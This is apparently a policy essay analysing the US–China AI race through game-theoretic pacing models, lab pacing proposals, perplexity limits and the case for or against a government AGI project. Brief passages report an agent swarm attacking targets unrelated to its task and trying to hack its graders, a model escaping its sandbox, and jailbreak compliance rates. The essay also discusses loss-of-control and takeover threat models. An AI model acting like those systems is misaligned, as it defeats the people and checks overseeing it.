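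The threat also depends on each country finding out that the other is racing. With the same numbers, a country that was sure it would never be caught would do better to race, no matter how far away AGI was.

### How a delay in finding out weakens restraint

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, look more closely at the time it takes to find out what a rival is doing. They study pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Several heads of AI companies now support it. In their model, each of two firms can change its speed at any moment, anywhere between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). AI is harmless below a certain threshold, which safety research raises at a steady rate g, slower than racing.

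Once the more capable firm goes above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment. The hazard is the rate at which such disasters occur, so a hazard of 0.5 means about a 39 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing models remain too powerful until safety research catches up.

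A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, and that the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold.

If both firms race instead of pacing along the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, this extra growth is worth the danger, and only racing is stable. A leader that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, which is 1, because its rival gains on it. When the hazard is above 1, avoiding the danger is worth even this loss, so a leader would slow down even if its rival kept racing, and permanent racing is no longer stable.

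Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much like in the coordination game in the RAND model.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys them. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then it has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g, and the rival can't erase that lead by racing too. The table applies their formulas to the same example, using the discount rate of 3 from their own illustrations. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

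| Hazard above the threshold | What is stable without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Only racing | None |
| 0.7 | Racing or pacing | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Only pacing | Any |

Transparency makes no difference when the firms have very little or very much to fear, but between those extremes it can determine whether an agreement holds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag.

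The model probably understates the harm a secret national project would cause. In the model, a hidden AI system earns no money and poses no risk until the firm deploys it, but a government could immediately use a hidden system for espionage or further AI research. A government could also keep a system hidden for much longer than a company that needs customers could.

Pacing in this model also requires the leader to wait while a firm that is behind keeps racing. Once that firm catches up, the two move forward together. If the leader is already too far above the threshold, it never waits, because the pause would be too long. For the United States, this kind of pacing would mean letting China catch up, which American chip controls are meant to prevent.

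### Warnings that give away progress

A lab that finds a dangerous capability in its own model can warn the public, so that others can repair their software or otherwise prepare. But a rival will read the warning too. Because more advanced labs find more dangers, the rival may conclude that the lab is ahead and speed up its own work, even if the warning contains no technical details. Ding models what the lab and its rival would do if both understood this.

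Suppose 60 percent of dangerous findings come from advanced labs (q = 0.6), and that the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the lab is advanced (u = 0.4). A faster rival lowers an advanced lab's payoff by 2 (K_H = 2) and any other lab's by 1 (K_L = 1). Giving a warning is worth 1.4 to the lab (b = 1.4), mainly because it makes an accident less likely. Preparing the warning lowers the lab's payoff by between 0 and 4 (C = 4), with every amount equally likely.

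If the rival never reacted, all labs would report whenever the cost was below 1.4, which would happen 35 percent of the time. But 60 percent of the warnings would then come from advanced labs, so the rival would want to react. If it always reacted, advanced labs would never report, since they would lose 2 to gain 1.4. Every warning would then come from a lab that wasn't advanced, so the rival would have no reason to react.

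In the only stable outcome, the rival speeds up after some warnings but not others. The fraction is b divided by K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u), which here is 1.4/2.8, or half. An advanced lab then expects to lose 1 in advantage from a warning, so it reports only if the burden of preparation is less than 0.4, which happens for 10 percent of its findings. Other labs expect to lose 0.5 and report 22.5 percent. Out of every 100 dangerous findings, advanced labs report 6 and the others report 9. Advanced labs therefore issue 40 percent of warnings, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not.

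So in this example, 85 percent of dangerous findings stay secret, and the labs with the most advanced models are the most secretive. A reward for reporting would help only up to a point. If it raised b to 1.96, advanced labs would report 14 percent of findings and others 31.5 percent, but the rival would speed up after 70 percent of warnings. Someone who checked only the published warnings would still find that 40 percent came from advanced labs.

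A confidential channel to defenders would work better. Suppose a confidential report is worth 1.2 to the lab, slightly less than a public warning, because it reaches fewer people who could help. The rival would then speed up after only 10 percent of public warnings. Advanced labs would report 30 percent of their findings, about half of them confidentially, and other labs would report 32.5 percent, all publicly.

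The confidential channel works because the rival can't see the reports sent through it. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents would send reports to the rival, so a government would still have a reason to keep quiet about dangers it finds in its best system.

A warning can speed up a rival. But if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of a disaster that would also harm it, its voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident, because otherwise it would have no reason to take on the burden of reporting. If the lab also gets subsidies or good publicity for warning, it may issue warnings that don't reduce the risk.

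### Why the results seem to conflict

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases danger, while Fudenberg and Koh want more transparency. The two results are compatible because teams in the first model learn how capable their rivals are, while firms in the second learn whether their rival is still keeping to the pace they settled on.

The two models differ most when two rivals know they are level. In the older model, the leader's advantage d is then 0, so its safety level is also 0 and disaster is certain. In the newer model, two level firms can keep to a safe pace forever if the hazard is high enough, because each can see if the other speeds up and respond. This can't happen in the older model because the teams choose only once.

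| What the rival can't see | What happens if it can |
|---|---|
| How capable each side is, when each chooses once | Both are safer if far apart and less safe if close |
| The same, when luck matters a great deal | Usually safer, because weak laggards stop gambling |
| Whether the other side has sped up | An agreement to hold back is easier to keep |
| That a lab has found a danger in its model | Others can defend themselves, but the rival may speed up |

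Ding's result also depends on the rival believing it can still catch up. If the rival learned that the lead was too large to close, it would have less reason to invest, much as a large gap makes the race less intense in the older model.

Two states trying to hold back would therefore do best with an arrangement that showed whether either was breaking a limit but revealed as little as possible about how good their models were. An inspector might confirm that no training run had exceeded an agreed size without reporting what the resulting models could do. The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, because the size of a training run is a clue to the model's capability.

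### What changes when the rivals are governments

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but the firms in their model care only about profit, so all they lose in a disaster is their future earnings. A government that also cares about its citizens' lives would have a stronger reason to pace its development.

Governments may also gain less than firms from advancing together, because two armies that improve equally are roughly where they started, while two companies with better products can both earn more. In the firms' model, this means a β close to α. If β is 1.8 instead of 1, the hazard needed to make pacing stable falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but racing remains stable up to a hazard of 1. Intense military rivalry would therefore make restraint possible at much lower levels of danger, but restraint would depend on trust over a wider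 range of danger levels. A government might also prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

The models also treat each side's resources as fixed, so a side can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such races are too short for large changes in military budgets. But the Manhattan Project had grown to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and a government frightened by news of a close rival could give its developers more money and chips as well as telling them to skip tests. It could also attack its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a one-round game between the United States and China in which each country's best policy is to sabotage the other.

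Neither country is a single team. American labs race each other as well as China, and in the original model, adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. When e and the highest capability are both 1 and all capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

Governments may also disagree about how dangerous the race is, though Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Suppose that, in their original one-round game, one country puts the shared cost c at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried country will race, and the more worried one will too if it knows its rival's estimate.

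## What reasons do leading developers have to hold back?

A leading AI developer might hold back because an accident would hurt it too, because safety research takes time, because lawsuits and public anger could hurt it more than a delay would, or because a bigger lead would alarm a rival state. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress, mainly because they feared accidents and wanted more time. Both companies have delayed or restricted particular models, but they have kept building stronger ones, and each wants its rivals to slow down with it.

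### Reasons to wait and reasons to press on

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents breached the security of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

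Whether one developer can reduce the risk of a catastrophic accident by holding back depends on who could cause it. If two developers each run an independent 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 19 percent, and it falls to 10 percent if one of them stops. But suppose only the winner of the race will have a system strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and the careful developer would run a 10 percent risk and its careless rival 20 percent. If the careful developer was going to win but drops out, the rival wins and the risk rises from 10 to 20 percent.

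Anthropic's case for staying ahead of China depends on the second possibility. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In American government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse by the public, and are weaker evidence of how carefully a Chinese lab would handle a system that might escape its control.

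More time is useful only if researchers have something to study. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) could now greatly reduce the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has also argued for using a lead to work on safety. But a developer could use the same reasoning to justify continuing, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models than from this year's.

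Liability gives a company a more selfish reason to be careful. American law already lets victims sue a company that failed to take reasonable precautions, and Amodei wants new AI laws to leave that right intact. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own. A court can't collect more than a company owns, so lawsuits do little to deter a developer from risking a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. People also can't sue over a secret system if they don't know it exists.

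Sam Altman has said that focusing more on safety will require some sacrifice from OpenAI but is worth it to keep people confident that American companies are developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But investors put pressure on developers not to hold back. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in June, the technology site The Decoder reported, and the company has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

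Developers talk least about the risk of alarming a rival state. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China go best when the United States is well ahead. If China were losing badly, it might make concessions, or it might start a secret crash programme.

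### What Amodei proposed

As recently as June 2026, Amodei wanted governments to regulate frontier models much like aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers check each model for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the government be able to block its release. Such a law would have restricted which models companies released, but not how fast they developed them.

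By 12 September he wanted to slow development itself. His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and a sudden acceleration since roughly the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He wanted companies not to halt training but to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. He expected that progress would "still seem fast". He proposed three steps.

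| Step | Who has to act | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's | Each company | Anthropic has committed itself and begun |
| Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, with government help | Proposals only |
| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | Washington, Beijing and others | A channel for AI incidents, but no limits on capability |

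The only binding commitment is the one to evaluators, and it applies only to Anthropic. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict output, so labs that agreed among themselves to slow down could end up in court.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following these rules voluntarily.

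Dario Amodei combines offers of cooperation with pressure on China. He welcomed the new incident channel, but he wants to keep export controls and supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz, he also argues that America's advantage is large enough for it to take reasonable precautions. Critics focus more on the pressure. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Alex Shultz accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

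In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he said in December he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he thinks China would never agree to such a freeze. Otherwise, he became somewhat more open to a pause within a few weeks.

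### The response from other developers and from Trump

Four days before the September essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that his first post reached 172 million views. Employees of the leading labs have also written an open letter on pacing. Employees usually have less to gain than a chief executive from shutting out competitors, though many own shares.

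OpenAI was already interested in slowing down. On 9 September the news site Axios published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). That week Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training would have freed chips for paying customers, so OpenAI would have lost less by pausing then than at most other times.

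Elon Musk replied to the essay with "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is a bigger risk than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But his company SpaceX owns the Colossus 2 data centre, and agreeing with Amodei didn't commit the company to using fewer chips.

Trump didn't want to slow down. In the week after the essay, he posted that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump's White House was more open to outside checks. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended that the whole industry adopt steps similar to embedded evaluators.

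### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose that control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They feared that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safeguards and human abilities improved.

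Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity to measure how capable a model is. In the first stage of training, a model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability. Researchers calculate the loss by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct fragments and reversing the sign. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

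OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that labs agree not to train a model with a loss below a certain figure until their methods for monitoring AI reach a particular milestone.

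A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit, which gradually loosens as algorithms improve. It applies to the result of the first stage of training, however little compute the lab used. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

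Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

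OpenAI's models illustrate the first problem. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. The difference came from training after the first stage.

A lab could easily game the measure by leaving most computer code out of the first stage of training and adding it later. The model would predict code badly when the lab measured its loss, but the finished model might be just as good. Each lab also tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at OpenAI. If all labs used one public test instead, they could train on it.

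Even an honest limit might not slow progress much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models gained capability without any improvement in perplexity about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. If the same were true of the leading labs, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit (16 to 34 months, given Ivanov's margin of error). He is unsure whether the estimate applies to those labs. The slowdown could also be smaller, because labs that couldn't improve the first stage would put more effort into later ones.

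Kaplan also wants evaluators inside the labs, while the OpenAI proposals don't name an outside verifier. Neither company's plan would reveal the loss of a model a government was training in secret.

### What the companies have done

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says it could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people believed were highly secure. The restriction gave defenders time to make repairs. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the same class.

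OpenAI's record is similar. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. But in early September OpenAI was running about 10,000 copies of a new internal model on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the August pause can't have stopped all its frontier work for long. Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". They may have meant a second pause, or a later part of the first.

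Late that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is better evidence of restraint than an essay, since OpenAI gave up a product it had presumably spent a lot of money training. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

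So both companies have made real sacrifices for safety, but the delays lasted weeks or months. These delays are consistent with Amodei's idea of pacing, under which companies keep training and releasing models, but also with ordinary product testing. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how fast each lab's best internal model was improving.

### Why withholding a model doesn't slow development

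An unreleased model can still write code and run experiments inside the company, so it can help build its successor, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow. Withholding the model might even speed this process up. Serving a popular model takes a great many chips, and a lab that can afford to lose the sales can use some of them for research instead.

Withholding a model reduces some dangers, since criminals can't misuse it and rivals can't distil it without access. But foreign researchers can't test it either, so they have to guess how good it is. If American labs' internal models improved quickly but the labs released only a weaker model each year, Chinese analysts might think that the labs were slowing down. If the analysts later discovered the gap, they might conclude that the apparent slowdown had been a cover for a secret project.

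Anthropic avoided some of this confusion by announcing Mythos Preview and describing what it could do. The announcement alarmed at least one Chinese security analyst, but it also meant Beijing didn't have to learn about the model through spies.

A company that withholds a model from the public may still give it to its government. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. He also reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. A foreign government that knew about both might struggle to tell a private company's caution from a state programme.

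### Are the leaders protecting themselves?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes but wouldn't let him design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants governments to require of its competitors. He also points out that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

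Karpf's case is strongest on the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose large fines. Evaluators whom Anthropic invites have no such power. They would depend on the company they were checking if it paid them well, and many would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much as the staff beside them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

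Amodei's call in November for a law requiring evaluators answers part of this criticism, though not the complaint that Anthropic wants everyone else to do what it already does. But a rule can help the company that proposes it and still make AI safer, so the motive alone doesn't show that the rule is bad. Regulators could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators themselves and paying them from a levy on all the labs.

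Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to show other companies how to do it safely, which encourages them to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but thinks a leader can raise safety standards more effectively than a company in second place. If Mowshowitz is right that even Anthropic's standards are much too low, its influence on others wouldn't make up for the faster race.

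Other critics say that China would continue developing AI while American labs waited. Amodei agrees that this would be a serious problem if the wait were long. But Chinese labs have far fewer chips, and Anthropic judged in May that American models were at least several months ahead. American labs could use part of that lead to work on safety and still be ahead, but not repeatedly, because each delay would shrink the lead.

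### "Only if others stop too"

In June, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown or pause would require agreement among well-resourced labs "at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". The labs would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had. Goldstein, who quotes the statement, notes that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China by name.

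The condition is reasonable for a long pause. Anthropic warns that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a lab that continued in secret could take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh's model also finds that a pacing agreement often survives only if each side quickly finds out when the other breaks it. Past arms-control regimes took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

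The condition is much less convincing for a short delay. A leader can use part of its lead for safety without anyone else's permission, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. American labs are also closer in capability to each other than to their Chinese rivals, so how long one can wait depends mostly on the other American labs. Washington could address that by passing a law or relaxing competition rules, without Beijing's agreement.

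A company could also promise to stop if everyone else does because it expects that they won't. The promise is more believable if the company helps bring about a general stop. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators and OpenAI has published its loss figures, which makes it somewhat easier for rivals to check what the two companies are doing. Neither company has publicly named a date or a capability at which it would stop if the others agreed.

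Amodei's plan may also make it harder to get China's agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A freeze at today's levels would leave China behind, and keeping the export controls would make it harder for China to catch up when the freeze ended. The United States might have to give up part of the lead that Anthropic wants it to protect in order to get a pause that China would accept.

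## Would an American government project make the race safer?

An American government project could protect advanced AI from theft, and it could slow development at home without waiting for rival companies to agree. But a crash programme to reach superintelligence first would give China a strong reason to race, steal or attack, and Washington could get most of the benefits by guarding and regulating the companies. The public knows of no such crash programme. The government runs an AI science programme, the Genesis Mission, and its security agencies examine some unreleased models. Neither is an attempt to build superintelligence.

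### The case for a project

The best-known case for a government project is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't expect formal nationalisation, but thinks the leading labs might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also calls it the only sane option.

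He argues first that a company probably can't protect its weights from Chinese spies who have made them their top target. If the weights were stolen, American precautions would be pointless, because the thieves would decide how carefully to run the system. He also objects to a chief executive having sole command of what could be the world's most powerful weapon, and he doubts that competing start-ups would slow down at a dangerous moment unless someone could force them all to.

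In another chapter, *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner says he wants a large lead because, like Bostrom, he thinks a leader with time to spare can use it for safety. A project with a two-year lead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to investigate worrying signs, while one with a two-month lead would probably press on. He has little hope for a treaty, because a country that broke one might gain a permanent advantage within months.

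Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in its report to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program", which AI Frontiers quotes as "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The only goal in that wording is to get there first, whereas Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the United States can slow down without falling behind.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is the most detailed work on security. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. National security professionals said that China might wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then quietly sabotage the lab so that Chinese companies could finish the work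 first.

Harris and Harris also found weaknesses in the supply chain that better physical security wouldn't fix. American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage, and factories in Taiwan make and package most of the chips. Replacing these suppliers would take years, so the government would have to start building secure sites long before it knew whether it needed them.

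Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Their evidence is mostly interviews with unnamed people, along with public cases of hacking and theft that fall well short of showing this for every lab. The last step of the sabotage scenario is also doubtful, since Chinese companies have far fewer chips to finish the work. Still, even a modest chance of such a theft would justify much better security. They recommend several measures that the government could take without a national project, such as helping to secure the companies' data centres. Their full plan would also use the project to disrupt similar projects abroad, which would confirm China's worst fears about the American one.

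### Would getting there sooner be safer?

Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in the RAND collection. She sees uncertainty about a rival's AI as the main danger, so she wants the period before AGI arrives to be short. She compares this period with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She adds that AGI might help leaders predict how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, so that fewer crises begin with a misunderstanding.

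Her historical example doesn't fit the argument very well. The United States had the atomic bomb throughout those years, so the crises came after the new weapon had arrived. Satellite photographs ended the missile-gap scare by giving Americans better information, which building missiles faster would not have done.

Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of compute, and she doesn't want countries to treat AGI as "a secret weapon". So her argument supports fast, fairly open development and counts against a hidden project. She expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If it would arrive much sooner even without a crash programme, such a programme would shorten the period of uncertainty by less.

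Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks racing itself is the main danger. He points out that companies sometimes used to hold finished models for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. A national project could end this competition between American companies, but it would also tempt two governments to cut corners in the same way, with fewer outsiders able to see them do it.

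Brundage would prefer the United States and China to agree on minimum safety and security standards and check that both sides meet them. He thinks each country might even benefit if the other protects its models well, because neither wants terrorists or a smaller state to steal them.

### The Manhattan Trap

The most systematic argument against a project comes from Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They take the assumptions that would justify a race and argue that the same assumptions make racing disastrous. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

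1. The first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A state that saw its rival approaching superintelligence would therefore have reason to attack the project or steal from it.
4. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be catastrophic to lose control of. It would also be hard to control, because it would have improved very quickly.
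5. Whoever commanded the system could overpower the rest of their own country too.
6. So both states would be safer if neither raced.

James Fearon and others doubt that superintelligence could let a country defeat a well-prepared nuclear power. If they are right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to start one. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strong against Aschenbrenner, who imagines millions of mouse-sized drones finding and disabling a rival's nuclear forces. It is weaker against someone who wants a project for a large but limited advantage, because that person can consistently believe that AI is worth a national effort and that China wouldn't go to war over it.

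Katzke and Futerman argue that if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, the United States would have nobody to race against. But the two countries might notice at different times, and American leaders might hope to finish before China "wakes up", as Aschenbrenner puts it. A publicly announced Manhattan Project would probably alert China at once, though, and the *Qiushi* essay suggests that some people close to the Chinese leadership already recognize the importance of superintelligence.

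**Theft or attack.** Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which China will keep pace if it can spy on the project and may attack if it can't. But a country with far fewer chips can't keep pace just by stealing ideas or weights. Fear of nuclear retaliation might deter an attack, although China could consider a limited cyberattack safe enough to try. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

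Rendall and colleagues find a related gap in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm.

Katzke and Futerman show that the danger of losing control is greater if superintelligence is decisive than if it isn't, but they don't estimate how likely loss of control is. A government might still prefer that danger to a Chinese victory. In their example, the United States builds superintelligence despite seeing a 10 percent chance of losing control, because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

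Small changes in these assumptions would reverse the decision. The United States would do better to hold back if inspections cut the chance of China building the system from 20 percent to 5, or if the American project had a separate 15 percent chance of provoking a ruinous war, which would raise the combined danger of building to 23.5 percent.

A government project would risk a seizure of power at home, but so would private companies. Aschenbrenner argues that the American armed forces could already seize power, and that the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept them in check. By contrast, he says, the special arrangements for governing AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". But he warns that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. Obedient machines would remove the same check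 on an American president. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, and they doubt that anyone could work these out properly in a race.

These points make a strong case against a crash programme for military dominance, but they don't show that both countries will hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first, not second as is usual.) With these values, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. But nobody has measured these payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be above 50 percent.

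Some people who want the United States to stay ahead still oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War". By March, he had joined Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks in warning that such a project wrongly assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance", according to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*.

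### What a centralised project could do for safety

A single project would have one clear advantage over competing companies, because its leaders could give up part of the country's lead to work on safety without a domestic competitor overtaking them. A law that made every lab pause under the same conditions could have much the same effect.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised government AI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AI development. Her seven safety features would help in principle, but each would be hard to maintain in a race.

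| Feature | How it would work | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report to leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in training scale, and when a model shows a listed dangerous ability | Tests may miss the ability |
| Pauses | Staff or leaders can stop work in an emergency, and each new stage needs evidence that it is safe | Leaders may think a rival is about to overtake them |
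| Expert board | Congress gives it the power to reject new training runs | It depends on what the project tells it |
| Risk monitoring | One team manages risks while another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Both teams answer to the same leaders |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for theft, threats of attack or a seizure of power | Frightened analysts may overestimate a rival |
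| Verification research | Engineers develop ways to check an international agreement, perhaps using controls built into chips | A rival may distrust American-designed controls |
| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much AI may do without human approval | Automated research may be the fastest way to win |

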